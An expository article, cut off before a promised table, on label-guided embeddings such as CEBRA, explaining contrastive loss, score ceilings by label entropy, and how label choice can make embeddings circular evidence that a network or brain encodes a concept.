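# Label-guided embeddings such as CEBRA and the risk of circular evidence that a network encodes a concept

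## How label-guided embeddings work and what they are asked to prove

A recording of a brain or an artificial neural network is a large table of numbers. Each row is a moment, each column is a neuron or artificial unit, and each entry is that unit's activity at that moment. Nobody can read a table with hundreds of columns by eye, so researchers compress it. They compute a point for each moment in a space of two, three or perhaps eight dimensions, then look at the shape the points make. "Embedding" refers to both the map from moments to points and the resulting set of points.

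Some methods compute an embedding from the activity alone. Others also use labels, which are variables the researcher records or defines for each moment, such as an animal's position or the direction of its next turn. In label-guided embeddings such as CEBRA, the labels help determine which moments should lie close together. CEBRA stands for "Consistent EmBeddings of high-dimensional Recordings using Auxiliary variables", according to its project page, and the auxiliary variables are the labels. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA with recordings from rats, mice and a monkey, but the code accepts any table of each unit's activity at each moment, including the activations of an artificial network.

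Points neatly arranged by label do not by themselves show that the network encodes the concept the label names. That conclusion also depends on how the method works and on what "encodes" means.

### A network that alternates left and right

In *Embodied decision making and the emergence of concepts*, Nicolas Rougier, a computer scientist in Bordeaux, advertised a PhD project about a simulated agent that learns to alternate between left and right turns in a maze. The project is to run from October 2025 to October 2028. The student is to find the conditions under which concepts such as "left" and "right" emerge in the network that steers the agent, and to prove that these concepts exist independently of an external observer.

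Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues, including Rougier, had already built such an agent in *From implicit learning to explicit representations* (2022). The agent moves at constant speed through a figure-of-eight maze whose two loops share a central corridor. Eight sensors measure its distance to the walls. At each step the network takes these eight distances as input and outputs one number, the agent's next orientation. At the end of the corridor, the agent alternates between turning left and right from one lap to the next.

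The network is an echo state network, a recurrent network (its units feed back into one another) whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. It has 1,400 units, and their activations change by the rule

$$\mathbf{x}[n] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}[n-1] + \alpha\,\tanh\big(W\mathbf{x}[n-1] + W_{in}[1;\mathbf{u}[n]]\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}[n]$ is the list of 1,400 activations at step $n$, $\mathbf{u}[n]$ is the list of sensor readings, $W$ holds the random connections among the units and $W_{in}$ the random connections from the sensors. The leak rate $\alpha$ is 0.0181, so about 98% of each unit's previous activation carries over to the next step. Training changes only the output weights, which turn the activations into an orientation. The team fitted these weights to example driving with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. To get the examples, they let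 a simple wall-avoiding program drive, with extra walls at the junctions to force each turn. They then removed those walls and collected the sensor readings for the same path. This gave about 50,000 steps, or 71 complete figures of eight.

The network never receives a signal for "left" or "right". An observer who can see only the junction will report that the agent alternates, while one who can see the whole maze might say that it repeatedly follows one long closed path. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues ask which description is true of the agent itself, and they warn that a researcher who assumes the agent alternates may search for neural correlates that do not exist.

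To apply a label-guided embedding here, the observer labels every step "left" or "right" according to the next turn. These labels were not in the network's training data.

### Activity as a moving point

If each unit in the maze network has its own axis, the network's state at one step is a point in a 1,400-dimensional space, and a lap is a curve through that space. Brain recordings can be represented the same way, with fewer axes. The rat dataset that Schneider and colleagues used had recordings from 48 to 120 neurons per animal, and each point represented 25 milliseconds of their joint activity.

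The agent repeats nearly the same path, so the curve traced by its activity stays close to a manifold instead of filling the space. A manifold is a set that can bend but looks like a flat space of few dimensions when one zooms in. Examples are a curve, which has one dimension, and the surface of a ball, which has two.

The shape of the manifold is directly relevant to the maze question. In the shared corridor, the sensors give much the same readings on every lap. The network's activity there could follow two strands, one for laps that end in a left turn and one for laps that end in a right turn. The strands could almost touch or lie far apart, but they can hardly coincide, because the network has to steer differently at the end of the corridor.

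An embedding represents the manifold, and the choice of method determines which features it preserves. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the activity varies most, so distant strands of the manifold stay apart and close ones merge. A trained neural network has more freedom to change distances, and can greatly enlarge a tiny difference or shrink a large one. With CEBRA's usual settings, every embedded point has length one, so the embedding lies on a sphere whatever shape the activity had.

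### Contrastive training, step by step

CEBRA learns its map by contrasting moments with one another. A single step of training runs like this:

1. Draw a reference moment $x$ at random from the recording.
2. Draw one positive sample $y_+$, a moment that ought to lie near the reference.
3. Draw $n$ negative samples $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, in the simplest case at random from the whole recording.
4. Compute an embedded point for each of these moments with the encoder.
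5. Score how similar the reference is to the positive and to each negative.
6. Adjust the encoder's weights so that the first score rises and the others fall.

The encoder is usually a small convolutional network. For the rat data, it had five layers and used ten consecutive time bins, a quarter of a second of activity, to produce each point in the embedding. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a competing method, notes that the encoder handles only a short window at a time, without an explicit model of how activity evolves, and that CEBRA has no built-in decoder. To predict behaviour from the embedding, users fit a separate decoder afterwards, typically one that predicts from the nearest points with known behaviour.

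The quantity that training minimises is the InfoNCE loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\psi(x,y_+) + \log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x,y_i)}\right], \qquad \psi(x,y) = \frac{\phi\big(f(x),f'(y)\big)}{\tau}$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random draws. References come from a distribution $p(x)$, positives from $p(y|x)$ and negatives from $q(y|x)$. The researcher specifies all three.
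- $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders for the reference and for the other samples. With a single recording they are the same network.
- $\phi$ is the similarity measure. By default it is the dot product of two points of length one, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they lie on opposite sides of the sphere. Negative squared distance is an alternative.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that rescales all the similarities.
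- $\psi$ is the rescaled similarity.

As an invented example, suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 to its reference, and three negatives have similarities 0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. At a temperature of 1, the loss is −0.9 + log(1.22 + 0.61 + 0.45), or about −0.08. If the positive were at a right angle to the reference (similarity 0), the loss would be 0.82. The closest negative contributes a little over half of the sum inside the logarithm. At a temperature of 0.1, it contributes 99.9%, so nearly all the repulsion acts on the closest negatives.

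According to CEBRA's documentation, temperature affects the look of the embedding more than any other setting, with values around 0.1 dispersing the points and values above 1 concentrating them. This matters for anyone who judges an embedding by eye. The documentation also recommends at least 10,000 rounds of training. Schneider and colleagues use the final loss to measure how well the labels fit the activity.

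### How the three modes choose positives

Most of what distinguishes one CEBRA analysis from another lies in step 2, the choice of positives.

In time mode (CEBRA-Time), which uses no labels, the positive is the moment a fixed interval after the reference. If the reference is a step halfway down the maze corridor, the positive is a step slightly further along on the same lap. The result is a time-contrastive embedding, and Schneider and colleagues call this use of the tool discovery-driven.

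Behaviour mode (CEBRA-Behaviour), also called hypothesis-driven, uses labels. With a discrete label, CEBRA picks the positive at random from all moments that have the same label as the reference. For a corridor step labelled "left", the positive could be any "left" step from any lap, including one where the agent was on the far side of the maze and the sensor readings were quite different. Negatives still come from the whole recording, so about half of them are "left" steps too. But every positive shares the reference's label, so the net effect over many rounds is to draw moments with the same label together.

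Continuous labels need a different procedure, because two moments rarely have exactly the same value. The supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (2023) uses the example of a rat on a straight track 1.6 metres long, with position as a continuous label and running direction as a discrete one. CEBRA calculates how much the position changed over a fixed interval from each starting moment in the recording. It then draws one of these changes at random and adds it to the rat's position at the reference moment. If the rat was at 80 cm, running right, and the change drawn is +6 cm, the positive is the moment, on any lap, when the rat was running right and closest to 86 cm. Alternatively, the researcher can draw positives from a bell curve of chosen width around the reference value.

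Hybrid mode trains the embedding on the time-contrastive and label-guided losses together. In one five-dimensional rat embedding, labels and time jointly guided the first three dimensions, and time alone guided the last two. The aim is to let the embedding also represent variation unrelated to the labels.

In typical use, labels only select pairs during training and are never input to the encoder. The trained encoder can therefore compute points for new activity without labels, which makes it possible to test on held-out data (recordings kept out of training). Researchers can also make the embedding drop a variable, such as which animal a recording came from, by sampling both positives and negatives evenly over it. According to the supplement, the sampling distributions in behaviour mode need have no connection to the process that generated the data.

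Some users choose the mode to express a hypothesis. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings across many brain regions, instead tuned the mode for each task and session by its performance on validation data, and found that behaviour mode often lowered performance on tasks that concern whole sequences. If the type of label does not match the chosen sampling option, CEBRA falls back to time mode, and a researcher who misses this could mistake a time-contrastive embedding for a label-guided one.

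Labels can guide an embedding in other ways. Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, built a generative model, which describes how the neural activity arises. It factorises as $p(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z}|\mathbf{u}) = p(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{z})\,p(\mathbf{z}|\mathbf{u})$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the label, $\mathbf{z}$ the embedded point and $\mathbf{x}$ the neural activity, so the label sets a prior expectation about where the point should lie. CEBRA has no such generative model. With discrete labels, it is close to the method of Khosla and colleagues in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which counts all samples of the same class in a batch as positives. Chen, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Neural Embeddings Rank*, object that CEBRA in effect treats a continuous label as many separate classes. Their method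 ranks all the moments in a batch by how far their labels are from the reference's label, and trains the encoder to reproduce that ranking. In monkey motor cortex, it produces a pinwheel-shaped embedding that closely resembles the hand movements used as labels.

### Four meanings of "encodes"

Suppose the observer of the maze runs CEBRA with the labels "left" and "right" and gets two clean clusters. The claim "the network encodes left and right" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

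The same ambiguity exists in other fields. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation". It distinguishes a state that carries information from one whose information is useful for the system's goals, is in a usable format, or actually affects what the system does. A rat's brain might carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls, in a form that is easy to read out, even though texture doesn't help the rat find the food. For embeddings, it also matters whether the concept shapes the geometry of the activity and whether training put it there.

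A concept is *recoverable* if some decoder can read it from the activity on held-out data. Whether it is recoverable depends on the kind of decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability in terms of the representation, the family of permitted readouts and the tolerated error together, so a concept may be decodable with a nonlinear readout but not with a linear one. In the maze, this standard is easy to meet. Similar sensor readings lead to opposite turns, so the activity must contain some difference, unless the agent's path along the corridor varies enough between laps for the sensors to pick it up. "Left" could be recoverable and nothing more if the two strands ran so close together that a decoder could barely separate them, while almost all of the variation in the activity followed the agent's position.

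A concept is *organising* if it shapes the geometry of the network's activity before anyone applies a label. Two widely separated strands of activity would meet this standard, but training might not have produced them. An untrained copy of the network, fed the same sensor readings along the same path, might form the same two strands because its random connections retain a trace of the previous loop.

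A concept is *learned* if it is present in the trained network beyond what the network's inputs and an untrained copy supply. If training had also changed the maze network's inner connections, they could have separated the strands along a direction of activity that had no effect on steering. The concept would then be learned but idle.

A concept is *used* if changing its internal trace changes the network's behaviour as the concept predicts. If we shift the activity from the "left" strand to the "right" strand midway down the corridor, the agent should turn right. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend such interventions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* because decoding cannot show whether a network uses a concept. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those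 signals predicted how people categorised it.

The four meanings are not stages that each require the one before. A difference too small to organise the activity might still determine every turn. Because the echo state network's internal connections stay random, its output weights could rely on a trace of the last loop that training did not create, in which case the network would use "left" without having learned it.

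The labels "left" and "right" determined which pairs of points were pulled together, so the two clean clusters may only reproduce the distinction that the observer supplied. Using the same information to shape a result and then as evidence for it is called circular analysis.

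## The case for labels as a test of a hypothesis

Schneider and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis that the neural activity can contradict. A researcher who labels recordings from a rat's hippocampus by position is guessing that the neurons do something similar whenever the rat is in the same place. Training searches for that similarity. If there is none, the embedding should have no structure, and the researcher should reject the hypothesis.

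### Why an unrelated label should fail

The encoder's only input is activity, so it can bring two moments together only through a feature that their activity shares. Suppose the observer of the maze agent tosses a coin at every step and labels the step "heads" or "tails". The "heads" steps then share no feature that the "tails" steps lack. The positives for a "heads" reference come from other "heads" steps and the negatives come from the whole recording, but both contain the same kinds of activity. Over many rounds, training pulls each kind of activity towards the reference about as often as it pushes that kind away, so the effects cancel.

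CEBRA's documentation warns users that the embedding "will collapse" on labels that the data do not encode, and calls this "a feature, not a bug." On this account, a researcher can use a collapse to rule out a label.

Schneider and colleagues also state formally that CEBRA will recover a mapping between the label and the activity if one exists, and will not learn a structured embedding if none does.

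Their supplement proves the first half under some assumptions. Each combination of the label and other, unrecorded factors must produce different activity. The recording must cover the label's values evenly, and the similarity measure must suit the way positives vary around the reference. Then the encoder with the lowest possible loss outputs the label, up to an affine transformation (stretching, rotating or shifting), and its output doesn't depend on the unrecorded factors. The second half follows from the formula for the loss. When the label is unrelated to the activity, positives and negatives have the same distribution, so the best an encoder can do is give every pair the same score.

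Both halves describe an ideal encoder with unlimited data. On a finite recording, a flexible encoder can also memorise accidental matches. The first half also assumes that different labels always produce different activity. If so, the label is already recoverable in principle, and the proof guarantees only that CEBRA will find it. A label that accounts for a thousandth of the variation in the activity meets this assumption as well as one that accounts for nearly all of it. So even in the ideal case, a structured embedding is evidence that the concept is recoverable, but doesn't show whether the concept organises the activity.

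### Testing position and direction in the hippocampus

The main demonstration uses the recordings from four rats that ran back and forth on the 1.6-metre track for water at both ends. Many neurons in the hippocampus fire mostly when the animal is in a particular place, so the obvious hypothesis is that the hippocampus encodes position. For the sake of argument, Schneider and colleagues also consider the hypothesis that it does not map space and registers only the direction of travel.

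"Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis" trained embeddings on neural activity from a rat running along a track, using position, direction or both as labels. It then repeated the training with each set of labels shuffled to break its link with the activity. With the real position labels, the embedding formed a smooth loop that followed the rat along the track and back. With shuffled labels, it had no visible structure. Of the three hypotheses, position and direction together gave the lowest loss, and the shuffled labels gave considerably higher losses.

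The team quantified the difference by decoding the rat's position from the embedding. They divided each recording into round trips and split these into training, validation and test sets, in a nested scheme with three folds. They chose the decoder's number of neighbouring points, from 1 to 25, on the validation trips and measured the median error on the test trips.

With position and direction as labels, the decoder reached an R² of 73.35% and a median error of 5.8 cm. With shuffled labels, R² was −49.90% and the median error was 44.7 cm. R² is the share of the variance in position that the decoder accounts for. It is negative when the decoder does worse than always guessing the average position, and at −49.90% the squared errors are about one and a half times as large as that guess would give. Always guessing the middle of this track would give a median error of 40 cm if the rat spent equal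 time everywhere, so the shuffled embedding was useless for locating the rat.

This is a serious answer to the charge of circularity. The trained encoder computes points for new trips from activity alone, so the labels of those trips cannot have affected where the points fall. Position can be recovered from the activity of these neurons.

Schneider and colleagues accept that labels can impose a shape on an embedding, and they criticize pi-VAE, the label-guided generative model, for this. They extended pi-VAE to use longer stretches of activity and found that its embeddings were inconsistent, with labels or without. They took this to suggest that the label prior strongly shaped pi-VAE's output. In contrast, CEBRA's label-guided and time-contrastive embeddings looked alike.

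### Counting holes

A loop in a plot may be an accident of the viewing angle, so the team also measured the embedding's topology, the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Betti numbers count, in order, a shape's separate pieces, the loops that cannot shrink to a point, and the enclosed cavities. A ring has Betti numbers (1,1,0) because it is one piece with one such loop and no cavity. The surface of a ball has (1,0,1) because it is one piece that encloses a cavity, and any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point.

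An embedding is a cloud of separate points, so the team had to infer its holes. They surrounded each of 1,000 randomly chosen points with a small ball and let the balls grow. As the balls merge, loops and cavities appear and later fill in. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes probably belongs to the underlying shape, while a short-lived one is probably just a gap between neighbouring points. The team set the threshold lifespan for each kind of hole at the longest one found in 500 embeddings trained on shuffled labels.

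The embedding with real labels had Betti numbers (1,1,0), which match a ring, and these stayed the same as the number of dimensions increased from 3 to 64. One trip around the ring corresponded to the rat's movement along the track and back. The shuffled embeddings had Betti numbers (1,0,1), as expected for points scattered over the whole sphere.

The ring is weaker evidence than the decoding error because the team trained on the full recording for this analysis, and the position and direction labels already supply part of a ring. But the comparison with 500 shuffled fits shows that CEBRA's training procedure and the sphere do not produce a lasting loop on their own.

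### Labels that did not take over

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that labels do not always dominate the embedding. A monkey moved a handle in eight directions. On half the trials it reached for a target (active movement), and on the other half a motor unexpectedly bumped its arm (passive movement). Schneider and colleagues trained embeddings of activity in its somatosensory cortex with target direction as the label, yet direction was less prominent than the difference between active and passive movement. That difference appeared whether they trained on the two kinds of trial together or separately. Direction was also harder to decode than hand position or trial type.

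In the other experiment, mice watched a 30-second film ten times. The labels for each frame were 768 numbers that the team extracted with DINO, a neural network trained on images. The team kept the tenth showing out of training, and from neural activity recorded during that showing they identified the frame to within a second more than 95% of the time. Decoding was poor when they shuffled the labels, which suggests that detailed labels alone were not enough to produce this accuracy.

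### The loss as a measure of fit

Besides using plots and decoders after training, Schneider and colleagues use the loss to choose between labels. They treat the label with the lowest loss at the same point in training as the best fit. This method requires a scale for interpreting the loss.

The raw InfoNCE loss depends on $n$, the number of negatives, because it contains a sum over them. Subtracting $\log n$ turns the sum into an average:

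$$L_n - \log n = \mathbb{E}\left[-\psi(x,y_+) + \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x,y_i)}\right]$$

For large batches, the result no longer depends on batch size. CEBRA's *Metrics* documentation page defines goodness of fit as the same quantity with the sign reversed, $S = \log n - L_n$, so higher is better. The score is in bits, so a loss computed with natural logarithms needs to be divided by $\log 2$, about 0.693.

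An encoder that has learned nothing scores about zero on this scale, and its embedding can be either a single clump or a featureless cloud. If all the points collapse into one, every pair gets the same score $c$, and the expression becomes $-c + \log e^{c} = 0$. According to Schneider and colleagues, a random scatter over the sphere gives roughly the same value, though how close it comes to zero depends on temperature. For an even scatter on an ordinary sphere at temperature 1, with positives unrelated to their references, $S$ is about −0.23 bits.

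The other end of the scale comes from a result in the supplement. The loss is lowest when the score of each pair is

$$\psi^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is any quantity that depends on the reference alone. In words, a pair should score highly to the extent that $y$ is more likely to turn up as a positive than as a negative. Putting $\psi^*$ into the loss, the average of $e^{\psi^*}$ over the negatives is $e^{C(x)}$, so $C(x)$ cancels and only the average of $-\log(p/q)$ over the positives is left. This is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p\|q)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The bounds are therefore

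$$-D_{KL}(p\|q) \;\le\; L_n - \log n \;\le\; 0$$

An encoder can do worse than the upper bound during training, but it could always get back to zero by collapsing.

### How many bits a label can earn

For a discrete label, the floor has a simple form. Suppose a fraction $P(k)$ of all moments have label $k$. Negatives come from the whole recording and positives only from moments with the reference's label, so a moment with label $k$ is $1/P(k)$ times as likely to appear as a positive for such a reference as it is to appear as a negative. The divergence for that reference is $\log(1/P(k))$. Averaged over all references, it is

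$$D_{KL} = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{1}{P(k)} = H$$

which is the entropy of the label, the average information gained by learning its value.

If the labels "left" and "right" are equally common, their entropy is 1 bit, so the loss can fall at most 1 bit below zero, because knowing the label halves the pool of moments that could be the positive. With eight equally common directions, the label cuts the pool to an eighth, so the limit is 3 bits. For an event that occupies 10% of a recording, the entropy and therefore the limit are only 0.47 bits, however clearly the neurons mark the event.

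These floors apply when the activity determines the label completely. If the activity on "left" and "right" steps overlaps, no encoder can separate all of them, and the lowest reachable loss on new data is between −1 bit and 0. The loss can therefore serve as a test of how well the activity distinguishes "left" from "right".

### Why the default settings stop at 0.82 bits

With CEBRA's default settings, even a perfect encoder can't reach the floor. It would have to score pairs with different labels infinitely lower than pairs with the same label, because a "right" step never appears as the positive for a "left" one. But the default similarity is the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the default temperature is 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2.

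The best available arrangement puts all "left" points at one pole of the sphere and all "right" points at the opposite pole. Pairs with the same label then score 1, and pairs with different labels score −1. Half of the negatives are of each kind, so

$$L_n - \log n = -1 + \log\frac{e^{1}+e^{-1}}{2} = -1 + 0.434 = -0.566$$

Dividing by 0.693 gives −0.82 bits. A researcher who knows that the floor is 1 bit and sees a score of 0.82 might conclude that the network encodes left and right imperfectly, even though no encoder could have scored higher with these settings.

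The same reasoning works for $K$ equally common labels. The best arrangement spaces $K$ clusters equally far apart, which requires at least $K-1$ dimensions, and the highest attainable score in bits is

$$S_{\max} = \log_2 K - \log_2\left(1+(K-1)\,e^{-\frac{K}{(K-1)\tau}}\right)$$

| Label | Entropy (bits) | Best score, temperature 1 | Best score, temperature 0.5 | Best score, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
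| 2 equal classes | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 4 equal classes | 2.00 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 8 equal classes | 3.00 | 1.31 | 2.22 | 3.00 |

With CEBRA's default of eight dimensions, the clusters in all three rows can be equally far apart. In a three-dimensional embedding, which many researchers choose for plotting, eight clusters cannot all be equally far apart, so the best score for eight classes is lower still.

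### Comparing labels fairly

A label can lower the loss by at most its entropy, so the raw loss cannot be used to rank labels of different entropy. In the monkey recordings, trial type (active or passive) splits the trials in half and can lower the loss by at most 1 bit, while target direction can lower it by up to 3. Direction could therefore have the lower loss even if the neurons distinguished trial types perfectly and directions only crudely.

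Suppose, for example, that the activity separates active from passive trials without error but shows only which quarter of the circle the target was in, so that neighbouring directions are confused in pairs. At the default temperature, trial type scores at most 0.82 bits, while direction behaves like a label with four classes and can score 1.16. Raw loss can therefore rank direction above trial type, even though direction is only partly encoded.

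The repair is to judge each label against what that label could have scored. One end of the range is its own ceiling at the temperature, similarity measure and number of dimensions actually used. The other end is the score of shuffled copies of the same label, which keep its entropy because shuffling leaves the number of moments in each class unchanged. A simple index is

$$\text{relative fit} = \frac{S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}}{S_{\max} - S_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

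with every score computed on held-out data. It is 0 when the label does no better than its shuffles and 1 when it reaches its ceiling. In the invented case, if the shuffled labels score zero, trial type gets 1 and direction 1.16/1.31, or 0.89, so the order is now right. The temperature still matters. At 0.1 the same activity would give direction a relative fit of 2/3, which is a better description of a label with only two of its three bits present. Researchers who compare labels this way should use the same low temperature for all of them.

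Continuous labels need the same care, because the ceiling depends on how tightly the positives cluster around the reference. If the rat covers the 160 cm track evenly and positives come evenly from a 10 cm window, the pool shrinks sixteenfold and the ceiling is 4 bits. A 20 cm window would lower the ceiling to 3 bits, even with the same recording. Schneider and colleagues note that researchers can estimate the floor of the loss numerically if they have specified both distributions, so they have the information needed for this correction.

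The reported loss was lowest for position and direction together. Adding direction raises the ceiling by up to one bit, since positives must now match the reference in direction too. But a model can gain that extra information on new data only if the activity at a given place differs between the two directions. A lower held-out loss for the combination than for position alone would therefore be real evidence about direction. The loss for position alone and the loss for direction alone cannot be compared in this way because they have different ceilings.

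### How researchers apply the reasoning

The documentation sets out a workflow that begins with CEBRA-Time. Users check its loss and plot, and try different encoder architectures, time offsets and numbers of dimensions until clear structure appears. They then train CEBRA-Behaviour with many labels and combinations of labels, and compare the losses to see which labels contribute to that structure. The documentation advises splitting the data into training and validation sets to avoid overfitting. The later steps are decoding, topology and comparisons between animals.

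In this workflow, users are supposed to find labels that match the goodness of fit of CEBRA-Time, but the comparison is unreliable because the two losses have different minimums. Schneider and colleagues say that the minimum for time-contrastive training is impossible to estimate, since it depends on an unknown distribution. A failed embedding is also ambiguous. The documentation recommends more training when an embedding looks like an even cloud, but an unrelated label should also produce one. Before ruling out a label, a researcher needs to show that the same settings succeed with another label that the activity is known to encode.

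In *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used CEBRA to study two groups of mouse neurons that drive eating. Their labels followed the events of a trial in order: 0 at the start, 1 when a door opened, 2 when the mouse left its shelter, 3 when it came near the food, 4 when it touched the food and 5 at the end. The score was continuous across the frames. They set aside 30% of the data for testing, fitted CEBRA to the real labels and to shuffled ones, and compared how well a nearest-neighbour decoder predicted the real labels from each embedding.

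This closely follows the logic of the rat experiment but tests a broad hypothesis. The score rises throughout the trial, so any activity that changes in a repeatable way from start to finish should outperform the shuffled version, whether or not it responds to the food. A label that only counted seconds would be a useful comparison. Kim and colleagues based their main conclusion on evidence other than the embedding. They fitted explicit models of need and motivation to the activity, and stimulated the neurons with light to see whether eating started and stopped as the models predicted.

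*Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* (2025) states the underlying expectation that, if certain behaviours account for much of the neural activity, the embedding should have clear structure compared with one from shuffled neural data. The team used hybrid mode and decoded behaviour with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 70% of the data and also tested it on 1,000 random permutations. This is an easier test to pass than Kim and colleagues' comparison, because the classifier was trained on real data and never fitted to the permuted data.

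*Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) compared labels by training separate CEBRA models on activity from a memory delay, with the stimulus the mouse had felt, the choice it made, or no label. The method suits rival hypotheses like these because two labels that each have two equally common values share the same 1-bit ceiling. At equal settings, a difference in held-out loss between them would therefore reflect the activity rather than the entropy of the labels.

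## The case that the embedding returns its own labels

A decoder that works on new laps shows that position can be recovered from the rat's neurons, but it doesn't show where the loop in the embedding came from. The sceptical view is that much of the loop came from the labels, so presenting the loop as a discovery about the hippocampus is circular.

### How selection creates an effect

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned that researchers often select part of a noisy dataset and then analyse it as if they had chosen it in advance. What they call "double dipping" distorts the results unless the quantity being tested is independent of the selection. The magazine *The Psychologist* quotes their definition of a circular analysis as one "whose assumptions distort its results".

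Suppose a researcher records 1,000 neurons before left and right turns, and none of them prefers either direction. Noise still makes the measured difference in firing rate vary between neurons, say with a normal distribution that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 spike per second. The researcher keeps the 50 neurons with the largest differences in favour of left turns. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so these neurons appear to fire about 2 spikes per second more before left turns, and a standard test on them would give a very small p-value. If the researcher records the same 50 neurons again, their average difference will be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.14 spikes per second.

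Selecting a region can bias a later test even when the selection and the test use different comparisons. In a simulation described by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The simulated researcher selects places where the response to A exceeds the response to D. In the same data, the difference between A and B is then significant (p < 0.01), although its true value is zero. Places where noise raised the response to A were more likely to be selected, and the same noise raises A minus B. If the noise in each condition is independent and equally large, on average half of the error in A minus D carries over to A minus B. Defining the region with independent data removes this bias.

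Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, call an analysis circular if it relies on data selected for showing the effect of interest or a related effect. Labeling data can also be a form of selection. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who split neurons into groups by their activity before a manipulation, and then find that the quiet group became more active. A CEBRA user who derived labels from the neural activity, for instance by clustering it, would have a similar problem.

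New data expose errors of this kind, but Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes another kind that they do not. Under this broader definition, an analysis is circular if it gives a model a test that the model will almost always pass, and then accepts the model because it passed. Circular analyses of noise produce findings that fail to replicate, while circular analyses of knowledge produce findings that replicate well but are redundant, because they explain the same feature of the data twice. Rubinov estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

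Sceptics mainly object that a label-guided embedding adds nothing beyond showing that the label can be recovered from the data. If position is recoverable, an embedding trained with position labels should produce an orderly map of the track, even on new laps.

### What the lowest loss requires

The formula for the best possible score of a pair, $\psi^* = \log(p/q) + C(x)$, is Proposition 1 in CEBRA's supplement. The proof asks when no small change in the scores could lower the loss any further. For each reference $x$, this happens when

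$$\frac{q(y|x)\,e^{\psi(x,y)}}{Z(x)} = p(y|x), \qquad Z(x) = \int q(y|x)\,e^{\psi(x,y)}\,dy$$

The scores are optimal when the negatives, reweighted by their scores, have the same distribution as the positives. Taking logarithms gives the formula, with $C(x) = \log Z(x)$. Schneider and colleagues also show that the loss is convex in the scores, so the minimum is unique up to the choice of $C(x)$.

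In behaviour mode, $p$ depends on the labels and $q$ is usually an even draw from the whole recording, so the ideal similarity of two moments depends on their labels and on how common those labels are. It doesn't depend on how similar the activity was at the two moments. The activity still matters because the encoder has to compute these similarities from it, and can't do so if the activity lacks the necessary information.

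Proposition 7 is the proof, already mentioned, that the best encoder outputs the label up to an affine transformation. It treats the activity as $\mathbf{s} = g(c, z)$, where $c$ is the label and $z$ is everything else that affects the neurons, such as thirst or attention. The function $g$ must be injective, meaning that different combinations of $c$ and $z$ always produce different activity, and references and negatives must cover the values of $c$ evenly. The requirement that the similarity measure suit the positives has two parts:

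- A moment with label $c$ is drawn as a positive for a reference with label $\tilde c$ with probability proportional to $e^{\phi(c,\tilde c)}$, where $\phi$ is the same similarity measure that compares embedded points.
- The labels lie on a sphere if $\phi$ is the dot product. If $\phi$ is a negative distance, they fill a convex region, such as a line segment or a disc.

Because $q$ is even, $\log(p/q)$ equals $\phi(c,\tilde c)$ plus a term that depends only on the reference, and the symmetry of $\phi$ makes the leftover terms vanish. The best encoder $f$ therefore satisfies

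$$\phi\big(f(\mathbf{s}), f(\tilde{\mathbf{s}})\big) = \phi(c, \tilde c)$$

for every pair of moments. If $\phi$ is negative squared distance, any two embedded points are as far apart as their labels. A map that preserves all distances can only rotate, reflect or shift, so the embedding is a rigid copy of the set of labels. Two moments with the same label land on the same point however much they differ in $z$. According to the supplement, training in this setting "will force an embedding space representing c and k, but not z", where $k$ is a discrete label.

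The function $g$, which describes how the network arranges its activity, is also missing from the final equation. The proof assumes only that $g$ is injective. The ideal embedding would be the same whether activity traced out position as a straight line or as a tangled curve that nearly touches itself. An orderly embedding therefore cannot show that the concept is *organising*.

Schneider and colleagues are open about this property. They describe the choice of pairs as a way to shape the embedding's geometry. They also use the theorem to explain that CEBRA decodes so well because the user picks both the variable to decode and the distribution of positives, and can easily make them match. The disagreement is about what a reader may infer from the resulting shape.

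### One track position, two shapes

For any network whose activity lets us recover position on a 160 cm track, we can label every moment with its position in centimetres and use negative squared distance as the similarity. If the assumptions of Proposition 7 hold, the embedding is then a straight line with the two ends of the track as far apart as possible.

We can also convert the same positions to angles, $\theta = 2\pi s/160$, where $s$ is the position in centimetres, and give CEBRA the cosine and sine of $\theta$ as the label. These labels lie on a circle. With the dot product as the similarity, the embedding is a ring on which the two ends of the track meet, even though the activity has not changed.

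The next table gives the distance between two positions in each ideal embedding, as a share of the greatest distance in that embedding.

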